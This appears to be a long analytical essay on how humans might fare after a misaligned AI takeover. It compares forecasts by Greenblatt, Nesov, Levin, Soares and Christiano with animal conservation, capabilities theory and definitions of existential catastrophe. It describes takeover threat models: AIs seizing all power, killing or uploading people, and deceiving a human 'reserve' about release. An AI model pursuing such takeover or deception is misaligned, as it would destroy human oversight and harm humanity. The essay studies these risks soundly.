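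*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises some pleasanter futures in which an AI also has the final say. A "benevolent dictator" enforces strict rules that most people like. A "protector god" preserves people's feeling of being in control and hides so well that many doubt it exists. They would live far better than people in the zoo, but would have no more power to overrule the AI. A "gatekeeper" leaves people the most self-government, because it intervenes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence.

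Tegmark also asked the public which future they wanted, and 14,866 people answered his *Superintelligence survey* (2017). The favourite was "egalitarian utopia", according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Life 3.0*. In this future, humans live alongside cyborgs and uploads (people whose minds run as software). Everyone has a guaranteed income, and there is no private property or superintelligence.

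The respondents chose to take part, and many probably found the survey through the book, so they may not represent the public. A question about favourites also cannot show how people rank the futures they dislike. Someone who voted for the egalitarian utopia might or might not prefer the zoo to extinction.

### What each form of survival would cost

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much an AI would have to give up to keep humans alive. He assumes that misaligned AIs, whose goals seriously conflict with their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. Unless they have some motive to spare people, he expects their industry to kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking Earth apart for material.

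The main cost of sparing people would be delay. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wants as many as possible loses some whenever it waits. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. His estimates cover the first three rows below:

| What the AI keeps | What happens to people | Share of the AI's future resources |
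|---|---|---|
| Earth | They stay on a habitable planet | Probably under a billionth |
| Human bodies | They live in shelters while industry destroys the environment | Less than preserving Earth |
| Uploads | They exist only as software | Perhaps a trillionth |
| Records | Nobody lives unless the AI later uses the records | No estimate, but presumably less again |

The figure for Earth is plausible if the AI wants galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), by Vladimir Nesov, puts about 4 billion galaxies within reach, and Nesov estimates that waiting loses one every few years. A year's delay would then lose roughly a ten-billionth of the total.

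If these estimates are roughly right, an AI with a weaker motive to preserve people will preserve them in a more diminished form. An AI willing to give up a hundred-millionth of its resources could easily keep Earth habitable. At a hundred-billionth, it might upload people but not accept the delay needed to save the oceans. At a hundred-trillionth, it might keep only a file of genomes and books.

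The difference in effort between uploading people and keeping their bodies alive may be smaller than it looks, however. To upload people, an AI would have to round them up and scan their brains before they died, which could take about as long as moving them into shelters. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt adds that once its industry was established, an AI could give humanity a whole star and lose almost nothing. An AI that spared people's bodies in the first few years could therefore easily treat them generously afterwards.

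### Why a low price may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their online supplement, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, adds that needing few resources to preserve humans would not give it a reason to do so. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. But most people don't keep the nearest anthill well fed, even though they could easily spare the sugar.

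Keeping Earth habitable would also take deliberate effort. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar panels, it would have to leave a gap that followed Earth around its orbit and direct the panels' waste heat away from Earth.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post makes a related objection. Suppose a shopper values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. She buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with humans but prefer an extra galaxy even more. Even a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars.

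Greenblatt replies that he has a different kind of caring in mind, in which an AI would give up a small share of its resources however rich it became. Some people give to charity this way, donating a tenth of their income whether it is large or small. His estimates of the resources needed to save people show how weak this motive could be and still be enough, but they don't show that an AI would have it.

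Greenblatt lists three main reasons why an AI with a motive to keep humans alive might still not act on it. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that slowed down would risk losing. Or an AI might never get around to such a minor goal, as often happens in human organisations.

### The odds of extinction

Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%. He attributes 15 percentage points to industrial expansion, about 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people or do something as bad to them, and about 5 to killing during the takeover itself. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

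0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

or about half of humanity. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the figures are most useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on trade. An AI might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. He also includes acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate each do something the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons.

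In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about humans, without outside incentive, to use more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, as long as the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two chances were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be about 84% (1 − 0.65 × 0.25). But Greenblatt agrees that they are linked, because both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds. The combined chance should therefore be lower than 84%, and it falls to 35% for anyone who finds the trades far-fetched.

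Trade could also encourage an AI to store people instead of letting them live. Another commenter points out that the AI would not know what its customers would want, and that it could sell stored copies to more of them. It would then resemble a seed bank that keeps samples in case someone requests them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine such a sale in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, where aliens buy a record of Earth and run digital humans in a zoo. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider nearly as bad as death. That expectation is reasonable for buyers who care about humans, but a buyer who is only curious might be satisfied with a copy.

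Greenblatt's figures depend on what he counts as death. He includes uploading someone who would object even after thinking it over, and changing someone so much without consent that they become a very different person. He also counts an upload that never runs as dead. If an AI killed everyone and kept perfect records, he would call that extinction, although a conservationist might say that humanity survived in an archive.

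John Clark Levin, who writes about the future of AI, thinks a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, and that an AI is unlikely to kill billions and leave the rest alive. He argues that people who saw the oceans begin to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can hold off disaster for a while, but once they fail, deaths can rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

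His point about resistance is strongest if the AI is only somewhat more powerful than its opponents. Greenblatt agrees that a weaker AI would probably kill more people to secure its position. An AI strong enough to ignore human resistance would not need to kill anyone to be safe. The airliner comparison is less persuasive, because an AI that wanted a zoo could choose how many people to keep, while nobody in a crash decides how many passengers survive.

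The two forecasts also differ less than they seem to. About half of Greenblatt's 50% average comes from cases in which everyone dies, so it does not mean that half of humanity is likely to die. Levin gives a 29% chance, not conditional on a takeover, that humanity either goes extinct or survives only as a tiny group in zoo-like conditions. His estimate doesn't separate the two outcomes, so it can't be used to judge how likely Tegmark's zookeeper is.

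### Whether an AI would care about weaker beings

All these forecasts depend heavily on whether an AI would care about people at all. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, debated this with Soares online. Christiano thinks society should try hard to avoid an AI takeover, which he believes would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he objects to treating death as nearly certain.

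Christiano begins with humans, the only example so far of minds that can build advanced technology. People kill cows when it serves their purposes, but many also care a little about what cows want. He thinks humanity would collectively give well over a millionth of its resources to helping weaker beings get what they want, so it would be surprising if AIs were almost certain to care a million times less.

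Christiano also argues that a mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and that evolution or training would hardly penalise a concern this small. AI developers train their systems to imitate humans and to treat people well. He acknowledges one good counterargument. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to reason their way around it, but developers keep training AIs as the systems become more intelligent, and that training could remove kindness wherever it gets in the way.

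Soares replies that most ways of caring about people's preferences would not give them what they want. An AI could grant the wishes people express, satisfy the desires their behaviour reveals, or work out what they would want if they were wiser. These approaches can lead to very different lives. Soares notes that a teenager with a foolish philosophy might commit to it permanently if someone gave him the power. Similarly, humanity might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up in a state it would have rejected at the start.

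Soares also doubts that humans care about weaker beings in the way Christiano describes. If $5 could satisfy the preferences of all fish, he might pay it, but he would rather spend the money helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise use the few resources it set aside for humans to turn them into something it liked better.

Christiano answers that when ordinary people try to help someone and find that the person hates the help, they try something else. They do not need a complete theory of what the person would ideally want. They can ask, and respect the person's autonomy and self-determination. Another participant adds that someone unsure how to help an alien species can always leave it alone.

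The treatment of Indigenous peoples supports both Soares and Christiano. American officials who sent Native children to boarding schools often believed they were helping, and the children's objections did not stop them, which is close to what Soares fears. India's policy towards North Sentinel is closer to Christiano's answer. To leave the islanders alone, India needs to understand only that they want outsiders to stay away.

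But leaving people alone requires somewhere for them to live. The Sentinelese can manage without India because their island feeds them. People in sealed shelters on a ruined Earth would depend on the AI for food and air, and the amount it decided to provide would limit how many children they could have. Christiano's kind of respect is therefore easiest to imagine if the AI preserves Earth, which is the option in Greenblatt's list that requires the AI to give up the most. An AI that cared even slightly in the right way might still be willing to do it.

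The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep existing humans and distort them instead of killing them. Christiano's argument works well against near-certainty that AIs will not care, but a single example of a kind species cannot support a precise probability that they will. Soares is right that an AI could keep people alive without giving them what they want.

### Selective conservation

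People who hope for a kind AI sometimes point to conservation, since humans protect many species they could wipe out. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that people mostly preserve what they find beautiful or interesting. Pandas have many defenders, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public attention, and some people would gladly eliminate malaria-carrying mosquitoes.

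People might also want to change the species they keep. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their hosts' flesh, which is extremely painful. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with advanced technology would leave the flies as they are, or would at least make the larvae produce an anaesthetic. An AI might find some human states of mind equally objectionable and create "a new breed of humans that have music or loneliness edited out of them".

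The first half of this argument is somewhat overstated, since conservationists have also worked to save small brown snails and obscure lizards, though often too late. But anyone who hopes humanity would be one of the favoured species needs a reason to expect an AI's tastes to resemble human ones. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that horses outlived their economic usefulness because some people like them, but replies that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans in that way.

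People have bred horses for centuries to suit human purposes, which makes the worry about an AI editing humans more believable. Custodians can also change a species without meaning to, as zoos do when their animals adapt to captivity. An AI that gave its most cooperative humans more room to raise children could make people more docile over the generations without editing a gene.

This objection is much weaker against Christiano, who does not rely on an AI that values humans as scenery or as part of nature. An AI that respected people's wishes would not remove music from their lives unless they asked it to. Some people might choose to be free of loneliness, but their consent would make that very different from an improvement imposed by a keeper. The objection does show that an AI's liking for humans would, by itself, be poor protection.

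### Comfortable disempowerment

Nesov is more optimistic about the quality of life under a superintelligence. He thinks the likely outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives comfortably on a tiny share of the universe's resources but never regains control of the rest. In the comments, he gives about a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity obtains a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1% chance that an AI warps people in ways they would reject. That leaves about 77% for comfortable disempowerment.

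He argues mainly that a superintelligence would have no use for humans. Farmers crowd chickens into sheds because it makes eggs cheaper, and conquerors have mistreated people whose labour they wanted. But an AI that could do everything better by itself would gain nothing from treating people badly. If it had already decided to give them some resources, using those resources well would require almost nothing extra.

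Nesov thinks training on human writing might leave an AI with enough concern for humans to keep them alive. He compares this to how most people would not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe. He also thinks early AIs might delay creating superintelligence until they knew how to make it share their values, which would help pass on any concern they had for humans. One commenter expects such AIs to speed up development instead.

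The argument about usefulness rules out some kinds of mistreatment, but not all. Tegmark's zookeeper doesn't need human labour, yet it keeps people in poor conditions because it enjoys watching them and cares little about how they feel. Zoos have often failed elephants through ignorance or lack of space. A superintelligence would have enough knowledge and space to solve those problems if it wanted to.

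Another commenter calls Nesov's outcome a very fragile equilibrium. If the AI valued humans slightly less, they would die out, and if it valued them slightly more, they would get a real share of power. Greenblatt's figures suggest a wide range between these extremes. An AI might keep people alive as uploads for a trillionth of its resources, and a share ten billion times larger, 1%, would still leave them a very junior partner. The scenario's weak point, as Nesov acknowledges, is that the AI might not care about humans at all.

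"Comfortable" may also cover more outcomes than it seems to. Nesov suggests that an AI could make humanity harmless by denying it direct access to the physical world. He writes that the plan using the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone at the start, then rebuild their bodies later or leave them as uploads. An AI that wanted to use even fewer could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as humans to raise the first generation. Nesov says this would kill the people now alive but preserve the future of humanity, while Greenblatt would call it extinction.

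The AIs in that plan would have the same role as the adult honeyeaters that taught zoo-bred males to sing, but would not belong to the species they were teaching. The AIs would also have to guess at whatever the archives left out, such as the casual talk missing from the Eyak recordings or the lives of communities that seldom wrote online.

Nesov's forecast also requires AIs to stop their own values from drifting for as long as humans depend on them. He thinks competent, well-coordinated AIs could do this. If they failed, nobody could take over the care of humans from a superintelligence that held all the power, whereas other institutions could take in the Peregrine Fund's condors.

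## The cases compared by what individuals are able to do and be

A superintelligence could keep a billion people healthy and content while deciding everything for them. Asking what each of them could actually do helps us judge how much they would have lost. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory called the capabilities approach around that question. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something of value, such as staying healthy, keeping friends or moving about freely.

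### Opportunities, resources and satisfaction

In a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", Sen compared two people with the same resources, one of whom is disabled. The disabled person may have to spend much of her money on a wheelchair and still be unable to enter many buildings, so equal resources leave her with fewer opportunities.

Measuring satisfaction does not solve the problem. If she is easily pleased and the other person is not, a government that tried to make them equally satisfied would give more help to the other person, who needs it less. Sen documented that people who live in deprivation may also lower their expectations to cope with it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011).

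What people can do with a resource depends on what Sen calls conversion factors. A bicycle makes a woman more mobile only if she can ride it, the roads are passable and her society allows women to cycle. Sen also separates opportunities from what people do with them. Someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional health; practical reason, or planning one's own life; affiliation with others; relationships with other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that every government should guarantee its citizens a minimum level, or threshold, of each. The ten differ in kind, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. A state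 with superb hospitals but no vote would still be unjust. Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list because he thinks communities should choose their own through public discussion.

### From people to animals

Nussbaum extended the approach to animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She judges an animal's opportunities by the form of life characteristic of its species. A chimpanzee can flourish among other chimpanzees without learning human language, so nobody has a duty to teach it. But a child with Down syndrome can flourish only as a human being, so society has a duty to give her every help in taking part in human life (Nussbaum 2006, *The Moral Status of Animals*).

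She does not regard everything an animal does in nature as good. A tiger suffers if it has no outlet for its predatory instincts, but she sees no value in the killing itself. She approves of the Bronx Zoo's solution, which was to give its tiger a large ball on a rope, heavy enough to resist like a gazelle.

In a March 2022 essay in The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum proposed judging captivity by whether animals can carry out their characteristic activities in attractive and typical surroundings. She thinks many fish, most smaller animals and some birds could do so in a good enclosure, but elephants and whales never could, because they need vast spaces and large social groups. A young orca taken from its pod also loses the chance to learn how to be an orca. She had filed a brief in support of moving Happy, the Bronx Zoo's elephant, to a sanctuary.

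*Justice for Animals* (2023) seems more favourable to zoos. According to a review for OpenGlobalRights, Nussbaum now argues that zoos could benefit animals by protecting them from hunger and disease, if they can still behave in ways reasonably typical of their species. She would also keep city cats indoors, away from cars, because cats can adapt to living indoors. The reviewer, a rights scholar influenced by her earlier work, objects that if animals can adapt, it is harder to say when confinement wrongs them.

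The objection has force, since an elephant that survives 40 years in a barn has adapted in some sense. Nussbaum needs to distinguish an animal that has found other ways to use its abilities from one that has stopped trying. Keepers can look for evidence of the difference, but the evidence will often be unclear.

### The ten cases

Four of the five things a custodian can preserve correspond roughly to items on Nussbaum's list. Freedom involves bodily integrity and practical reason. Welfare covers life, health, emotions and play. Culture depends on thought and affiliation, and self-government is a form of control over one's environment. The fifth, numbers, matches nothing on the list because only individuals have capabilities.

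For plants and animals, the last column below shows whether they could persist without managers.

| Case | Numbers | Freedom | Welfare | Culture | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svalbard seed vault | 1.4 million samples | Not applicable | Not applicable | Farmers' skills not stored | No |
| Frozen ferret and rhino cells | One more ferret founder; no rhino calf yet | None in the freezer | None in the freezer | Not stored | No |
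| Père David's deer | From 18 to over 14,000 | Partly regained | Little evidence | Little evidence | Probably, at Dafeng |
| Captive breeding lines | Often rise | Little before release | Regular food, but inbreeding does harm | Survival skills may disappear | Weakens over generations |
| Honeyeaters and Hawaiian crows | Captive flocks grew; few or none left in the wild before releases | Regained by released birds | Safer in aviaries | Honeyeater song partly restored; many crow habits unrecorded | Not yet |
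| Zoo elephants | About 1,000 Asian elephants | Little | Often poor | Transfers break up groups | No |
| California condor | From 22 to 607 | Regained by about two-thirds | Frequent lead poisoning | Little evidence | Not while lead deaths continue |
| Eyak, Myaamia and Hawaiian | Few fluent in Eyak or Myaamia; more Hawaiian pupils | More choice than in the boarding-school era | Not measured directly | Partly restored | The Miami run their programme; Hawaiian speakers share control |
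| Indigenous peoples | From perhaps 50–200 Sentinelese to large nations | Varies widely | High suicide rates in some communities | Partly rebuilt after boarding schools | Partial for US tribes; nearly complete for the Sentinelese, but insecure |
| Humans under a superintelligence (forecasts) | None to billions | None to wide | None to high | Archives to living societies | Always subject to the AI |

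Custodians have been best at restoring numbers. Animals multiply once they are safe and fed, and releasing them can then restore much of their freedom. The ability to live without managers returns more slowly, because it often depends on people outside the programme. The condors' keepers can breed more birds, for example, but hunters decide whether to use lead bullets. The Menominee people regained their legal status after 12 years, but only because Congress reversed its decision.

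Culture was hardest to restore without a living teacher. Sen's conversion factors, which affect whether an individual can turn a resource into an ability, help to explain why. A recording is a resource, but young honeyeaters could not learn a song from one by themselves. Unlike the birds, the Miami already had another language in which to study and explain old documents, so they could learn from them without a fluent speaker of Miami.

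In several cases, numbers rose while individuals' abilities declined. The honeyeaters' zoo flock grew as its song shrank to a kind of juvenile warble. Hatcheries can fill a river with steelhead whose descendants breed poorly there. The condors' freedom conflicted with their health, because they swallowed more lead as they began to find their own food.

Nussbaum's thresholds include no formula for resolving such conflicts, and she does not want one capability sacrificed for another. *Justice for Animals* recommends working towards a world in which the conflict no longer arises, according to WellBeing International's review of the book. This is good advice in the condors' case, since lead-free ammunition would make foraging safer. It is less useful to a keeper who has to decide this year whether to release a crow that may soon die.

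### Contented captives

Nussbaum rejects the view that a life is good exactly to the extent that it feels good. On that view, people in Max Tegmark's "happiness factory" would lack nothing if an AI ran it so well that nobody was ever bored or wished to leave. Nussbaum accepts that captives often do not miss what they have never known, and doubts that animals raised in small cages dream of open country. But she thinks even "a comfortable immobility" would be wrong for a horse, an elephant or a gorilla, because movement and company are part of living well as one of those animals.

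For the same reason, she welcomed a US appeals court's 2016 ruling against a Navy sonar programme. She told Lauren Kane in an interview that the sonar kept whales from migrating, breeding and feeding as they would have chosen, and that the court did not need to find that the sonar caused pain.

Someone who cares only about how lives feel can object that a captive is no worse off if it never notices the loss, and that "impoverished" may describe only an onlooker's distaste. This is a good objection for simple animals, since it is hard to name anything that a snail loses in a clean, well-stocked tank.

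It is less convincing for people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and argued that they would have reasons not to plug in. They want to write a book or raise a child, not just to feel that they have. Some of this reluctance may be attachment to the life they already have, which someone born in the machine would not share, but that person would still not have written a book or raised a child, whatever they believed.

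Measuring welfare alone is practical because a keeper can weigh a crow's hunger against its boredom on a single scale. Nussbaum thinks this advantage doesn't justify the consequences. If only the total matters, pleasure for many can outweigh great misery for a few, and a higher total can justify creating huge numbers of lives that are barely worth living. An AI could raise its total by packing more people into the factory.

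The two views seldom conflict over real zoo elephants, because most of these elephants are not content, and the company and space Nussbaum wants for them would probably also make them feel better.

### A species in its place

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks that concentrating on individuals misses what conservation is for. In *Duties to Endangered Species*, Rolston (1995) describes a species as a living lineage that passes through its members and adapts to its surroundings over time. Another rhododendron replaces one that dies, but when the last of the species dies, a lineage many thousands of years old ends permanently. He calls human-caused extinction "superkilling" and considers the lineage more important to protect than any one plant or animal.

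Rolston considers habitat part of a species lineage's identity: "A species is what it is where it is." He argues that a species can be preserved only where it lives. Zoos and botanic gardens can provide a refuge, but in his view they only lock up a collection of individuals and "amputate the species from its habitat".

Rolston can explain losses that Nussbaum cannot. She requires sentience for moral status, so in her view a seed has no capabilities to lose. For Rolston, it matters that field mustard seeds stopped evolving when they went into storage, while their relatives outside evolved to flower earlier. He would also see a loss in hatchery trout that were healthy and well fed but had adapted to tanks.

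His claim about zoos goes too far, however. If the deer at Woburn Abbey were not Père David's deer in the full sense, it is unclear what returned to China in 1985. He defines a species as a line of descent, and that line continued in England. Captivity away from the marshes interrupted part of what he values but did not end it, since some members of the line were later able to live in marshes again.

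His view is also dangerous if anyone applies it to people, because a custodian could then rank the human lineage above individual people. And humans have lived in so many environments that it would be hard to say which is their proper place.

### Sovereignty for wild animals

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka base their argument on political communities. They propose that domesticated animals should be citizens of human societies, while animals in the wilderness form sovereign communities of their own. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka explains that sovereignty protects a people from outsiders who would expel them, take their land or pollute it from across the border. He thinks wild animals have a similar "right to place". Outsiders may help, but only in ways that don't undermine the community's autonomy.

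If developers drained a marsh and moved every deer to a spacious park, each deer might keep all its capabilities. Donaldson and Kymlicka could still object that the developers had taken land that was not theirs, a wrong that a list of individual opportunities would leave out. Likewise, the lead in a condor's food resembles pollution from across a border, and people owe it to the birds to stop it.

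Nussbaum doubts that any animal community is independent enough for this. In another essay in The New York Review of Books, adapted from *Justice for Animals*, she argues that humans now control every habitat and can choose only the type and degree of their stewardship. She visited a sanctuary near Wellington, New Zealand, where the birds are free because people control the space. A high fence keeps out cats and rats, but the birds can fly away.

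She is right about who holds the power, but having power over a place does not give anyone the right to govern it. India controls the sea around North Sentinel Island, yet the islanders still have a claim to run their own affairs. Donaldson and Kymlicka can accept that humans dominate the planet and regard that domination as the wrong to be corrected.

The philosopher Oscar Horta (2013) objects in *Zoopolis, intervention, and the state of nature* that sovereignty would make sense only if wild animals mostly had good lives, and that they do not. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die in pain soon after birth. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to benefit individual animals. But large-scale intervention would not necessarily help. Nussbaum, who also cares about the suffering of prey, warns that people know too little to interfere with predation across whole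 ecosystems and would probably cause a disaster.

*Wild Animal Protectorates* (Hooley 2022) argues that Donaldson and Kymlicka stretch the idea of sovereignty too far, and that this obscures a state's duty to stop its own citizens from harming wild animals. It proposes treating wild animal communities as protectorates, modelled on states under another state's protection. The model fits the condor well, since managers treat poisoned birds and try to change the ammunition hunters use. But it should worry anyone who hopes to apply it to people, because Chief Justice Marshall put the Cherokee in much the same position when he compared them to a ward with a guardian.

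In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), Donaldson and Kymlicka answer earlier critics, including Horta, by defending the moral importance of belonging to a bounded community. Their case is strongest for peoples, who can say where their community begins and what they want from outsiders. A herd of deer has a home but makes no laws, and humans would have to decide for it which kinds of help respected its autonomy.

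### Individuals and the survival of the group

Nussbaum's focus on individuals makes many conservation efforts hard to justify. She "attaches no ethical importance to increased numbers as such" and thinks the survival of a species may matter for scientific or aesthetic reasons but is not itself a matter of justice. The conservationists who caught the last wild condors took freedom from living birds largely for the sake of birds that did not yet exist. They could reply that lead poisoning might have killed the captured birds anyway, but a zoo that sends a healthy elephant away from her companions to breed cannot make that defense.

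The size of a group can still matter to individuals indirectly. A young honeyeater cannot learn its song if the nearest adult male is 100 km away, and a lone speaker of Eyak has nobody to joke with. Some scholars call opportunities like these collective capabilities, because people can have them only together. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns replies that individuals can still be what ultimately matters, even if they need a group to live well. On her view, a custodian has good reason to keep a language community large enough for its members to talk and teach, but may not force anyone to stay in it.

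This explains why a group should survive while it has members who need one another, but not why anyone should bring a northern white rhino calf into the world when only two of its kind remain. People can accept Rolston's answer to that question without letting the lineage override the calf's interests.

### Wishes shaped by confinement

If captives learn to want only what they have, any custodian who asks them what they want will look generous. Sen tries to avoid this problem by defining capabilities as opportunities to live in ways that people "have reason to value". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko (2019) point out that this phrase has three possible meanings. It could mean what people have themselves reasoned is valuable, what they would value after proper reflection or public discussion, or what is valuable whether or not they agree.

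A man born in the happiness factory might think about his life and approve of it. If his own reasoning settles whether his life is good, an AI can shape his outlook and then satisfy it. If his judgment counts only after proper reflection, someone has to judge what he would have concluded. If some things are valuable regardless of his opinion, the AI can overrule him for his own good, as American officials did with the parents of Native children.

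Custodians can reduce both dangers by offering real alternatives. If the man could visit the world outside, live there for a while and return, his decision to stay would be much better evidence than his contentment.

Captivity can also change what a species is like, which is harder to correct. Nussbaum compares an animal with its species' form of life, but generations of captive breeding may change it, as they did for white-footed mice. If keepers update the standard to match, captivity will seem to suit the animals better and better, but if they keep the old one, they may release animals into a life that no longer suits them. Nussbaum can reply that her standard has always required people to judge which natural abilities are valuable, so it need not follow every inherited change, but the custodian, or whoever advises it, then makes that judgement too.

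### Capabilities that a custodian can withdraw

A person who has all ten capabilities can lose them the next day because someone more powerful has changed their mind. The philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. Other scholars think the capabilities approach already has much in common with Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that people need both to achieve something and to be able to count on keeping it.

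A custodian can take opportunities away by withdrawing help, the main danger for condors, or by starting to interfere, the main danger for the Sentinelese. People in an AI's sealed shelters would face both dangers.

Nussbaum wants countries to protect capabilities in their constitutions and to give animals legal standing, so that a human guardian could sue on their behalf. Hawaiian-speaking families already have a version of this legal protection.

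But a court can protect the weak only if the powerful obey it. The Cherokee lost their land despite a Supreme Court ruling in their favour, and a superintelligence that held all the power could ignore a ruling just as easily.

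## Whether permanent diminishment is an existential catastrophe

People in an AI's reserve might live well, but no court could enforce a ruling against their keeper. Under several widely used definitions, this would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as human extinction, though many people would consider it tolerable.

### Definitions

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts such disasters into four classes. They depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum:

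- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

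"Dismally" means that the future contains only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly repair the loss. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AIs.

The requirement of permanence causes trouble when a disaster has a small chance of being reversed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves people only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if people did escape, the loss would not have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Under this definition, the regime's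 takeover is one catastrophe, and losing the last chance of escape is a second. They call an event that greatly raises expected value, such as an escape, an existential eucatastrophe.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) returned to potential, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing destroys no potential, because the best future could still happen. If it means the value humanity could expect if it always acted for the best, the definition leaves out disasters that happen because people don't act that way. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, which makes Ord's definition equivalent to the one from 2015.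 She suggests 90% as the threshold for a "large fraction", though she considers 50% reasonable too.

She also considers counting only the value that the world actually goes on to lose. That is simpler, but it would mean nobody could be certain that a takeover was a catastrophe while any chance of recovery remained.

Expected value depends on whose probabilities one uses. Suppose a regime's inner circle knows that AI has made its rule permanent, while everyone else still has good reason to hope. When the public learns the truth, its expectations collapse, but its prospects are no worse than before. Greaves wants to count the takeover as the catastrophe, rather than the discovery, so she considers what an event would cause and ignores what it would merely reveal. People in a reserve could easily be in the public's position, since an AI might let them believe they could one day leave when it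 never meant to allow it.

### Records, a closed reserve and a reserve with an exit

The table applies these definitions to three futures. In each, an AI takes the rest of the universe and creates nothing of value with it. "Records" are genomes and books from which someone might rebuild humanity.

| Definition | Records only | Comfortable reserve, no exit | Comfortable reserve, some chance of release |
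|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Yes, unless someone rebuilds humanity | No | No |
| Bostrom: permanent and drastic loss of potential | Yes, unless rebuilding is feasible | Yes | Unclear |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: large loss of expected value | Yes, unless rebuilding is likely | Yes | Yes, if the chance is small |
| Ord's potential, read as the best future still possible | No, if a full recovery is possible | Yes | No |
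| Value actually lost, as considered by Greaves | Yes, unless humanity recovers | Yes | Only if release never comes |

The fourth row is hard to accept because it implies that everyone could be dead and humanity's potential would still be intact, as long as an AI might one day use a file.

The case for calling permanent diminishment an existential catastrophe depends heavily on the assumption that the AI creates nothing of value. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a future in which machines replace people but are not conscious, so great wealth exists with nobody to enjoy it. If the AIs instead had long and excellent lives, intelligent life from Earth might be fulfilling its potential while humans lived in a reserve, and his definition would not count that as a catastrophe.

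### A reserve with a billionth of the universe

Suppose that the value of a future is proportional to the resources people can use, and that the whole reachable universe is worth 1. An AI gives people a billionth of it. With probability q, it later releases them and hands over the rest. Without the AI, they would have had everything. The expected value of their future is now

(q × 1) + ((1 − q) × 10⁻⁹)

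and the expected loss is

(1 − q) × (1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1 − q

| Chance of release (q) | Expected loss | Catastrophe if the threshold is 50% | Catastrophe if the threshold is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999999% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 80% | Yes | No |
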